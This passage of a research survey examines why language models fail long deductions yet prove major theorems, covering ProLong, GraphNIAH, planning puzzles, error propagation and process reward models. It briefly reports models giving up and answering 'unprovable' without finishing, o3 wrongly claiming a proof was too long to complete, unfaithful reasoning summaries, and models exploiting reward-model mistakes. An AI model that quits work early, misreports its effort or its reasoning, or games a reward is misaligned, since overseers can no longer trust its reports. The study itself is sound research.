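| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 1,557 | 17,059 |
| 22 | 2,425 | 6,381 | 5,604 | 62,071 |

An ordinary Prolog interpreter solves even the largest of these in about half a second.

All eight models did well at shallow depths, but most approached chance (50%) beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 until depth 12, but its accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 remained accurate up to depth 16 and fell to 67% at depth 20.

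As the programs grew, several models increasingly answered "unprovable" whether or not a proof existed. A model that always gives this answer scores 50%, the same as chance.

The length of the answers also suggests that the models stopped before finishing the proof. Four of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth. At depth 22, that is less than four tokens for each statement in the proof, while the program itself uses about seven for each rule or fact, so these models cannot have written out the whole proof. The 64,000-token cap on most outputs might have hindered a model that tried to, but these four stopped far short of it. The two Qwen3.5 models instead ran out of tokens before answering, in some cases at depth 10, even though they could write 82,000.

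### Right answers for the wrong reasons

When a model says that a conclusion is unprovable, its reasoning should identify the fact that is missing. Al-Negheimish and colleagues checked this at depth 22 for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. OpenAI keeps GPT-5.5's full reasoning private, so they used the summaries that it provides. GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times out of 100, with these reasons:

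| Reason given | Answers |
|---|---|
| The fact that was really missing | 34 |
| Another condition, which could in fact be proved | 21 |
| A vague and incomplete argument | 15 |
| None, only the answer | 14 |

So at least 21 of the 84 cases had the right answer but a wrong argument. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse, identifying the right missing fact in only 11% of its 91 correct "unprovable" answers. It also rejected 97 of the 100 provable conclusions, wrongly claiming that the program didn't support some condition.

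GPT-5.5 itself classified the reasons, and the researchers checked 10% of them by hand. A summary can also leave out a fact that the full reasoning mentioned, so 34 may be too low.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues call this reasoning unfaithful, but the audit doesn't establish that. If a model answered "unprovable" because it overlooked a fact, a statement in its reasoning that the fact is missing is false but accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

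### Depth or length?

Deeper ProLong questions come with longer programs, so either could be responsible for the decline. To separate them, the team generated 50 programs with a maximum depth of 10 and asked questions of different depths about each one. The table gives the average accuracy of four open models, three of them from the Qwen family:

| Depth of the question | Program generated for that depth | Shared program (about 2,600 tokens) |
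|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% (133 tokens) | 85.5% |
| 4 | 97.8% (351 tokens) | 77.3% |
| 8 | 84.3% (1,329 tokens) | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% (2,543 tokens) | 68.3% |

In the last column, accuracy falls as depth increases although the length stays the same, so depth matters. At depths 0 to 8, accuracy is also lower there than in the previous column, so length matters too. In a statistical model of the results, the two effects were of similar size.

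The first row is the most informative because at depth 0 there is nothing to deduce, and the models only have to check whether a fact is in the program. They were wrong nearly 15% of the time when the program was longer. The error rate would probably be lower for the best models, since one of the four is very small and some of the errors may be answers that ran out of tokens. Still, a model that makes mistakes on single facts will make many more in a proof that needs 229 statements.

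### Later models at real forks

ProLong shows that models can fail without forks, but it can't show how they behave at one. The newer *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tests models on problems with real forks. NIAH stands for "needle in a haystack", a type of test that hides relevant facts in a very long text. Here the facts are citations between scientific papers, all published after the models' training data ends. The model must decide whether it can get from one paper to another by following citations in either direction.

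The text is about 170,000 tokens long and includes unrelated material, such as computer code or essays. A false path as long as the true one leaves from each end, so a model has to search whether it starts from the first paper or works backward from the second. The table shows the share of correct answers, by the number of papers on the path:

| Model | Path of 8 | Path of 16 | Path of 32 | No path (32-paper problems) |
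|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 15% | 5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 35% | 33% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 90% | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Each figure is based on only 14 to 22 questions, but the pattern is clear. Most of the models answered "no" to nearly every question once the paths were long. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model overall, began to fail only on longer paths than the others, and then it leaned towards "yes".

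A further experiment shows that some models give up when given the option. In a multiple-choice version, exactly one of four papers was reachable. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Sol, picked the right one 68% of the time, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model 72%. Tran and Saparov then added a fifth option, that none of the papers was reachable, and changed nothing else. Their accuracy fell to 14% and 15%. Both models chose the new option on more than 80 of 100 questions and wrote roughly half as much before answering. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%.

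The results on the counting questions are consistent with this. When asked how many papers were reachable, GPT-5.6 Luna undercounted 98 times out of 100, and its typical answer was 30% of the true count.

All these results come from the lowest reasoning setting. On the path-length test, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote only about 1,340 tokens per question, compared with 19,400 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Every problem has at least 99 other papers connected to the starting one, so Sol hardly had room to list their titles. Its collapse may therefore reflect a short search rather than poor search ability. Tran and Saparov varied the reasoning effort for three other models. GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 38% to 48% at high effort, using eight times as many tokens, but the other two models did not reliably improve. Nobody has reported the same test for Sol.

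### When the model already has the plan

If bookkeeping is a separate weakness, models should fail on long tasks even when they don't have to plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a dictionary that assigned numbers to many common words. The model received words one after another and had to add their numbers to a running total, so it never had to decide what to do next.

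Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of the runs. Its accuracy on each new word also declined, partly because models became more likely to err when their own earlier errors were in the context. Reasoning models did not have this problem, and they could carry out many more steps in a single response: more than 100 for R1, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and more than 2,100 for GPT-5.

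If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. The number of steps at which its success rate falls to s is then

H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of one half, H is 69 steps when p = 99% and 693 when p = 99.9%.

The same arithmetic may explain part of the steep drop on DeepRD. A model that finds the right arrow 99.5% of the time, at any chain length, would complete 73% of chains with 64 arrows, 28% of those with 256 and 0.6% of those with 1,024. If a problem has eight branches of 100 arrows each, a thorough search may need 800 lookups instead of 100. More branches would then make accuracy collapse on shorter chains, even if the model searched every branch systematically.

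DeepRD cannot rule this out, because it compares chains and branching graphs of equal depth, and the branching graphs contain many more arrows. A fairer test of how models handle choices would compare a graph with two branches of 100 arrows each to a single chain of 200.

Other work also finds that models fail at long tasks because they make errors while carrying out the steps. According to *LEAD* (2026), splitting a long task into isolated steps makes models more reliable than just shortening the text they have to read. With the right support, a model can keep exact records over many steps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a run of 196 tool calls, each depending on earlier ones, to compute MD5, a digital fingerprint that a single wrong bit would spoil. The method used repeated sampling to make the arithmetic reliable.

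The strongest models are better at looking up single facts than at combining them. *Section 6*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's scores on graphs that fill between 256,000 and a million tokens. The model scored 97.7% at finding the nodes that point to a given node, but 80.0% at breadth-first search, which combines many such lookups.

Models also fail for reasons other than misreading. *LogicGraph* (2026) uses problems with several valid proofs, and the models it tested seldom misunderstood the premises. They more often drew invalid conclusions or relied on too few premises. As the proofs got deeper, the models also explored fewer of the alternatives, often before their success rate had fallen much. Of these results, this is the closest to the original finding about forks, although a model that has found one good proof has little need to find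 another.

Models can also misjudge how much work a proof needs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got fewer than 40% of the proofs right on the longest problems in the ProofGrid benchmark. On one problem, o3 wrote that it did not have enough time because a full solution would run to several hundred lines, but R1 solved it in 62 lines.

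## How can models fail long deductions and yet prove major theorems?

Between October and December 2026, AI models settled three famous open problems in mathematics and computer science. In the same year, researchers found that reasoning models failed on Prolog proofs that an ordinary interpreter completes in half a second. Differences between the models may explain part of this contrast, since the laboratories used unreleased models for at least two of the three problems and the tests used public ones. But the two kinds of task also differ in what information the model starts with, how much it may write, and whether it gets feedback when a step is wrong.

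### Three results from late 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of simple conditions. Some methods are faster than trying all 2ⁿ combinations, but the hypothesis held that the worst-case running time of any method must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later and presents a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

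According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The result has a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic's statement on the paper's origin does not give the number of attempts, so it is unclear whether the 14 million tokens include failed ones.

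Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the theorem OpenAI checked in Lean correctly expresses the refutation, but for a slightly weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper. Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. The refutation matters a great deal to theorists, but it won't make any practical problem faster to solve.

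The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on November 20 and released it as 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge worked closely with Claude to find it, starting from a known argument for an analogous theorem and steering the work toward a setting where something similar might succeed. Claude then supplied much of the technical route, including steps that surprised Alpöge.

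Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes an independent check of all 175,187 files. The files compiled and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and both Lean's own checker and a separately written one accepted the proof. On November 26, a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines also passed.

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. Six papers dated December 4, which OpenAI attributes to an unnamed internal model, disprove it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that a counterexample exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. That proof uses a different argument from the lead paper's and does not cover the papers' further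 claims, such as that there are infinitely many counterexamples. GeekRadar does not mention human input or the number of attempts.

These results don't show how often models succeed. Williams notes that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, but we can't compare that total with a benchmark score without knowing how many problems its models tried and failed to solve. Failed attempts lower a benchmark score but don't invalidate a proof the model eventually finds. A model that could settle one in a thousand open problems would be a historic achievement, even though it would score only 0.1% on a benchmark made up of them.

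### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers had already argued about failures on simple-looking tasks in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made arbitrarily large. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In checker jumping, two groups of checkers swap places along a row. In river crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

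On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning training did as well as or better than the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and beyond a certain size the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less, even though they had tokens left. Putting the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt hardly changed the point at which they failed. The length of the solution was a poor guide to difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it failed at river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

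Lawsen replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written with Claude and partly as a joke. Two of the objections were serious. River crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but the Apple team included such puzzles and counted them as failures. For large towers, the full list of moves would not fit within the permitted answer length. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the models wrote a correct one.

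A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If writing down one move takes about ten tokens, the list alone has this length:

| Disks | Moves | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The limit was 64,000 tokens, too few for a complete answer from about 13 disks on. But accuracy had already dropped to about zero at ten disks, where the full list of moves would have fit several times over. The token limit therefore explains the failures on the largest towers but not the earlier collapse. The program for 15 disks doesn't explain that collapse either, because the recursive solution is in many textbooks and a model can write it down without being able to work through a thousand moves one by one.

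Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked for the Tower of Hanoi moves in small batches to keep each answer short, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. When they left out the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles, the models solved ones with more than 100 pairs. Lawsen was therefore right that unsolvable puzzles explained the river-crossing failures, but mostly wrong that answer length explained the Tower of Hanoi failures.

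Size alone is a poor guide to how much planning a river-crossing puzzle needs. If the boat holds four, many pairs can cross by repeating one routine, in which two pairs go over and one pair brings the boat back, until everyone is across. No choice along the way has distant consequences. Five pairs with a boat that holds three make a much harder puzzle, although its solution is far shorter.

### Sliding tiles

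The 8-puzzle avoids both of Lawsen's objections. It has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a 3-by-3 grid, and the player slides tiles until they are in order. Every solvable arrangement takes at most 31 moves. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four models 50 of these puzzles and did not let them run code. GPT-5 Thinking did best, solving 30% when the prompt contained examples of a simple search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle under one type of prompt and none under the other two. It usually failed by making an invalid move.

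Schepanowski and Ling then removed the need to work out which moves were valid. At each turn, a program listed the valid moves, the model chose one, and the program updated the board, for up to 50 moves. No model solved any of the puzzles. The models got stuck in loops or chose moves that brought the board no closer to the goal.

Every step was valid but no attempt reached a solution, which looks like greedy reasoning, but the procedure also made planning harder. The model received only the current board, the permitted moves and its previous move, so it had to plan again at each step without its earlier plan. GPT-5 Thinking solved some puzzles when it wrote out a whole solution and none when it had help with the rules, which suggests that the change of format partly caused the failures.

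### Towers of blocks

In April 2026, a team at Google DeepMind published much better results on one of the Apple team's four puzzles. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld. The model received a shuffled list of facts, such as that block 7 is on block 4, and had to build a new tower from certain goal blocks. In the main version, each goal block is in a different tower, and the shortest plan has

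C = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1)

steps. Here T is the set of goal blocks, and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b. Each of those has to be lifted and put on the table, which makes two steps. Each goal block except the lowest then takes two more steps to lift and stack. With three goal blocks under 3, 2 and 0 others, the shortest plan has 2 · 5 + 2 · 2 = 14 steps.

Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. On problems with about 25 or more, LAMA, a conventional planning program, either failed or found increasingly wasteful plans. Bohnet and colleagues report that Gemini produced a valid plan for about 58% of the problems in this series but a shortest plan for only 21%, so nearly two thirds of its valid plans were longer than necessary. These totals contradict their statement that the model's plans were optimal whenever it succeeded.

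The main version also requires little choosing between branches. A simple procedure always gives the shortest plan: take the goal blocks in order, clear whatever is on top of each one, and stack it. A greedy reasoner could do this perfectly if it tracked the towers accurately. LAMA struggles because it is a general program that has to search for the plan this procedure produces directly.

When each tower contained two goal blocks, the best move could depend on what the model would need later. The success rate stayed at about 58%, but the share of plans that were as short as possible fell from 21% to 10%, and valid plans were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary.

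### Errors that add up

One explanation for this contrast is that models plan well enough but make mistakes when they carry out long plans. The best evidence for this comes from the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. When the prompt included the algorithm, the models had nothing left to plan, but they still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it.

A checker can stop single errors from ruining a long proof. If a proof takes 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, then without correction it completes the proof with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about once in 23,000 attempts. If a program rejects each faulty step at once and the model tries again, the same model will almost certainly finish, after trying about 1,010 steps on average. This assumes that a second try at a step is as likely to succeed as the first.

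Lean can catch mistakes in mathematical proofs, while the models in the Tower of Hanoi and ProLong tests had to notice their own. That could account for much of the gap. It can't be the only cause, though, because models failed at the 8-puzzle, which needs at most 31 moves, even when a program ruled out every invalid move. Models can also sometimes carry out long plans without a checker. Bohnet and colleagues cite earlier work from 2025 in which frontier models produced valid plans of up to 1,194 steps.

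### What the tests forbid

A model with access to a computer would write a short search program for the 8-puzzle, which is why Schepanowski and Ling excluded code. It could also use code to handle DeepRD's graphs and ProLong's programs. A test of whether an AI system can do such tasks in practice should allow its usual tools, and many of the reported failures would then disappear.

This is a good reason not to read the puzzle results as limits on what AI systems can do, but it is weaker as an explanation of the theorems. A breadth-first search quickly finds a path through a graph of a few thousand arrows, but it would not find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because the number of valid steps at each point is practically unlimited. Code can take over calculation and bookkeeping, but something still has to decide which lemmas (intermediate results) are worth trying to prove.

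### Many attempts and a checker

Perhaps a model doesn't have to choose its steps very well, provided that it can try often enough and a checker can recognize success. Claude wrote 14 million tokens to find the 3-SAT algorithm, which is about 220 times the cap on most answers in ProLong and about 10,000 times what GPT-5.6 Sol wrote per question on the citation paths. With that many tokens, a model can take wrong branches and still find a proof, and the user sees only the proof that worked.

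But a checker that only accepts or rejects finished proofs doesn't show which branch to take at a fork. If a proof has 20 forks with two branches each and the model guesses, it needs about a million attempts on average (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). If the same proof is split into four lemmas that can be checked separately, with five forks each, each lemma takes 32 attempts on average, for a total of 128.

*An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval et al., 2026) describes a project organized in this way. The project concerns the original, three-dimensional conjecture, which Grigori Perelman had proved two decades earlier. Mathematicians prepared a blueprint of the proof with explicit milestones. AI agents worked on the milestones in parallel, and the mathematicians could see where the agents were stuck and help.

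The milestones in that project came from a known proof. For an open problem, somebody has to guess them, and a lemma can be true and provable but useless, just like a misleading step. Choosing milestones is proof planning on a larger scale. Alpöge did part of this planning for the Riemann hypothesis. If the 3-SAT algorithm involved no human input, the model must have done all of the planning itself.

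*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also shows that feedback from a checker is not sufficient. It tested 13 models on formal proofs of 200 graduate-level mathematics problems. Each model had up to 40 turns to search Lean's library, run code and read the error messages. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 33.5%, and the next best model 18.5%. Models that ran more code tended to do better, but the relation was loose. GPT-5 scored 17% with very few runs, while Grok 4.1 Fast ran a lot of code and scored 4%. Some models spent their turns searching for lemmas that don't exist.

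These models were from 2025 and had a budget of roughly a dollar per problem, so their scores are weak evidence of what the laboratories' internal models can do. The differences between models are more informative, because all had the same checker and the same number of turns.

### Training and familiar ground

Models may simply be good at the kinds and sizes of problem they were trained on. The lookahead experiments support this: small transformers trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed just beyond that range, while a 600-million-parameter model trained with a curriculum reached around 250. Developers have much more reason to train models on mathematics than on shuffled lists of a thousand arrows between meaningless numbers. Bohnet and colleagues similarly interpret the less efficient plans for towers with two goal blocks as a fallback the model uses when its learned strategy no longer applies.

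No model has trained on anything like a proof of 17 million lines, but the relevant size may be that of a single lemma. If each lemma is similar in size and kind to proofs in the training data, a very long proof can consist entirely of parts within the model's range. This similarity would then explain how the model proves each lemma, but not how the model or the mathematician found an arrangement of lemmas that adds up to a proof.

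Knowledge of mathematics may have provided that arrangement. In the 2022 experiments, text-davinci-002 did much better on true ontologies than on invented ones because it could use facts learned in training. Similarly, someone who knows number theory can choose among the valid steps in a proof by noticing that a few resemble something that worked before. DeepRD's invented words remove this advantage. The search for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis began with such a resemblance, and the 3-SAT paper cites 92 earlier works.

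In the true ontologies, however, the model could know the conclusion in advance. A model that relied on prevailing opinion about the Exponential Time Hypothesis would have been misled, because a large body of work assumed the hypothesis was true. If knowledge helped in that case, it must have been knowledge of methods.

Bohnet and colleagues tested the effect of familiar words by rewriting the Blocksworld problems as operations on an abstract graph. As the number of goal blocks increased, failures began at around 90 and became consistent after 150, earlier than with the original wording. In another series, which also increased the height and number of towers, the model solved larger problems in the abstract version than in the original but made more errors on smaller ones. Familiar words made the model more reliable but were not necessary for long plans. This version of the puzzle has hardly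 any difficult forks, so it can't show how much knowledge helps in choosing between branches.

Williams suggests that the skill needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. Both familiarity explanations would predict this limit. An explanation based on checkers differs slightly, predicting that models will do well wherever a program can test the result, even in fields that are new to them.

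### An experiment that could decide

The existing comparisons change too many things at once. A better test would use theorems that mathematicians added to Lean's library after the model's training ended. Their proofs are available for comparison, and the experimenters could change one condition at a time while keeping the total number of tokens the same:

| Change | What a large effect would support |
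|---|---|
| Replace all names of concepts and lemmas with invented words | Knowledge guides the choice at forks |
| Give the model the lemmas of the known proof, in order | Planning is the bottleneck |
| Withhold the checker's verdict until the proof is finished | Errors add up unless something catches them |
| Divide the tokens among many short attempts instead of one long one | Repeated attempts replace foresight |
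| Forbid all code except the proof itself | Tools do much of the work |
| First train a copy of the model on longer proofs from other fields | Training sets the limit |

The first change is the hardest to make properly. A strong model may recognize a familiar concept from its definition, whatever it is called, so knowledge could matter even if the effect were small.

A cheaper experiment would start with DeepRD instead. The experimenters would take two-branch graphs with a lookahead of 300, where o3 found 10% of the paths, and add a program that rejects any arrow not in the list and, on request, returns all the arrows that leave a given node. This would prevent the two mistakes common in R1's reasoning, inventing arrows and overlooking them, but leave the choice of branch to the model. If a model then solved nearly all of the graphs, its earlier failures were due to such mistakes. If it followed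 one branch to the end and did not return to the fork, it would be reasoning greedily even with accurate information about the arrows.

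## How far can the intermediate steps be trusted?

When Lean has accepted a proof, readers don't have to trust the model that wrote it. Most chains of thought come without such a check, so readers have to judge whether each step is valid, whether the steps lead to the goal, and whether the text reflects what produced the answer. A chain of thought can have some of these properties without the others, as some possible answers to Fae's problem show. As before, cats are mammals and carnivores, mammals are warm-blooded, carnivores are meat-eaters, and the question is whether Fae the cat is warm-blooded.

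| What the model writes | Valid steps? | Reaches the goal? | Reflects how the model got its answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fae is a carnivore, so Fae is a meat-eater. My guess is "true". | Yes | No | Yes, if the model did guess |
| Fae is a meat-eater, and every meat-eater is warm-blooded, so "true". | No | Only through an invented rule | Possibly |
| Fae is a mammal, so Fae is warm-blooded, so "true". | Yes | Yes | No, if the model wrote "true" only because every example in the prompt did |
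| No rule says that cats are mammals, so this cannot be proved. | No | No | Yes, if the model overlooked the rule |

A program can check the two middle columns, but not the last.

Right answers with faulty steps are common in some tasks. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) had models multiply four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size the models had not trained on. At least one error appeared in the written steps for 82.3% of the right answers. The models may have memorized some of the products.

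### Twenty steps and four forks

Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and each step the model writes is valid 99% of the time. All 20 are valid with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Suppose also that the proof contains four forks, and that the model picks the right branch 80% of the time and never backtracks from a wrong one. It then picks the right branch at all four forks with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The chance of a valid chain that reaches the goal is 0.82 × 0.41, or about 34%.

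Multiplying the probabilities like this assumes that the errors are independent and that the proof needs every step. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states both conditions.

On these assumptions, confirming that all 20 steps are valid raises the chance that the chain reaches the goal only from 34% to 41%, because a validity check does not test the choices at the forks.

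Backtracking makes a much larger difference. If each fork has two branches and the model returns from a wrong one with probability r, it gets past a fork with probability 0.8 + 0.2r:

| Chance of returning from a wrong branch | Success at one fork | Success at all four | Success with 20 valid steps as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 41% | 34% |
| 50% | 90% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 98% | 92% | 75% |
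| 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |

The total cannot exceed 82% unless the model also repairs invalid steps. The table does not include the extra steps that detours add. An invalid step on a detour does no harm if the model abandons it along with the branch, but in the 2022 proof about Alex, the model based its answer on such a step.

### How errors spread

Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They represented each solution as a graph of small calculations and sorted the mistakes by type. A local error is a wrong calculation from correct inputs, while a propagation error is a correct calculation from wrong inputs. The share of fully correct results fell sharply in the deeper layers of the graph, and propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones.

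The team concluded that the models could carry out single steps but failed to plan and combine them. The error counts do not support the claim about planning. An early error carries into every step that depends on it, so a model with a perfect plan and occasional arithmetic errors would also produce mostly propagation errors.

The same paper gives a formula for what happens when recovery is possible. Let sₙ be the chance that the chain is correct after n steps, ε the chance that a correct chain goes wrong at the next step, and c the highest chance that a wrong one recovers. Then

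sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) · sₙ₋₁ + c

In a long chain, this limit on success approaches c / (c + ε), which is zero if the model never recovers. Dziri and colleagues were considering accidental recovery, in which a second mistake happens to restore the right value, and they expected c to be tiny. But the equation also applies to a model that notices and repairs its errors. If ε is 1% and the model has a 10% chance of repairing a broken chain at each step, it is right about 92% of the time after 20 steps, compared with 82% without repair. With more steps, its accuracy levels off at about 91%.

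But real errors are not independent. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by AI agents, models that carry out tasks such as fixing software over many steps. A wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. After their first mistake, the agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake.

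Such clustering leaves more chains without errors than the 82% found by multiplying the chances for single steps. If 1% of all steps are wrong but errors come in runs of five, a new run begins at only about 0.2% of steps, and 96% of 20-step chains contain no error. But once a chain has gone wrong, more errors are likely to follow.

The agents' mistakes occurred in an order similar to that in the 2022 proofs. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them followed from an earlier error, and failures mostly began with errors in reasoning and planning. Recovery depended heavily on feedback. Software agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered because their environment exposed the errors, while agents operating a computer noticed their mistakes more often but stayed stuck.

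A correct step can also rest on a wrong result from much earlier. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests data analysis over many turns, errors in handling earlier work made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and a larger share of other models'. The most common of these errors was using a wrong result from a previous turn in a turn that was otherwise correct, so a reader who checked only the current turn would miss it.

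In the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, a model's earlier errors made new ones more likely. Planting wrong answers in the history had the same effect, even on models with more than 200 billion parameters. Reasoning models did not show this effect, perhaps because their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

Models are less reliable at correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, describes an apparent paradox in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors on math problems, while DeepSeek-Chat, a much stronger model, corrected only 16.7%. In the original study, *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of the problems in a set of 500. If it attempted all 500, it made only 30 errors and corrected 5. Those 30 were probably the hardest problems in the set, so the comparison does not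 show that weaker models are better at self-correction.

### What a step checker can catch

A validity checker, like Saparov and He's program, catches invented rules and faulty deductions. It accepts misleading steps because they are valid by definition. To catch those, a checker must also test whether each step brings the proof closer to its conclusion.

A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a chain of thought. Developers use the scores to choose among possible next steps or as rewards in training. The meaning of the scores depends on how the steps in the training data were labelled. For the PRM800K dataset, people marked steps in mathematical solutions as good, neutral or bad. For the Math-Shepherd dataset, a program cut each solution off after each step, had a model finish it several times from there, and scored the step by the share of attempts that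 reached the right final answer.

Pisano and Navigli (2026) point out in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* that scores of the second kind measure usefulness rather than validity. If a model invents the rule that every cat is warm-blooded, it will almost certainly then give the right answer about Fae, so the invented rule would get a high score.

Pisano and Navigli instead took their labels from planning puzzles, in which a conventional planner can work out exactly how good each action is:

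| Label | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Non-executable | 0 | The rules do not allow the action |
| Dead end | 0.25 | The action makes the goal unreachable |
| Backtracking | 0.5 | The best plan must now return to an earlier state |
| Suboptimal | 0.75 | The action is allowed but belongs to no best plan |
| Optimal | 1 | The action belongs to a best plan |

A validity check only distinguishes the first row from the others. The step from "cat" to "carnivore" would be a dead end if Fae's prover could only follow the arrows forward, but would count as backtracking if the prover could return to "cat". The score of a misleading step therefore depends on whether the model can recover from it.

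Pisano and Navigli generated about a million labelled steps and report that adding them to existing training data improved process reward models in mathematics and elsewhere. The puzzles are short, with best plans averaging about eight actions, because the researchers excluded very long ones.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, defined the value of a step as the change it makes to the chance of success:

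progress = P(right answer after the step) − P(right answer before it)

The probabilities depend on the model that finishes the solution, which the team calls the prover. Suppose the prover picks arrows at random and never turns back. From "cat" it proves that Fae is warm-blooded half the time, from "mammal" always, and from "carnivore" never. The step to "mammal" then scores +0.5 and the step to "carnivore" −0.5. But both steps score 0 if the prover backtracks from every dead end and so always succeeds, or if it never succeeds. In line with this, Setlur and colleagues found that the prover should be neither too strong nor too weak.

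In tests on Gemma 2 models, a search guided by progress scores was more than 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. But the scores are meant to help a model find the answer, and Setlur and colleagues accept that incorrect steps may sometimes help it do so, so a reader who wants a proof also needs to check that the steps are valid.

Scoring each step by how good it looks on its own can lead a search to a dead end. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that for any scorer that prefers one option to another without looking ahead, there is a problem in which the preferred option leads to no reward and the rejected one leads to an arbitrarily large reward. Because the score ignores what comes later, the reward can be placed behind the option with the lower score.

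The team also tested this on questions that a model answers by following links in a database, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B. When the program chose each step by its immediate score, it often fell into traps at the first step and rarely recovered. Looking a few steps ahead avoided many of them. The methods did equally well when the researchers forced the right first step, and all of them failed when the researchers forced the trap. These results come from a small model with a program selecting its steps, so they do not show that current reasoning models behave this way when they can backtrack freely.

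Process reward models can also be wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that because they learn their scores from data, they can be biased or badly calibrated, and a model trained on their scores can learn to exploit their mistakes. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) tested scores estimated by sampling, as in Math-Shepherd, on a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Their average F1, a measure of accuracy, was only 27.7 out of 100.

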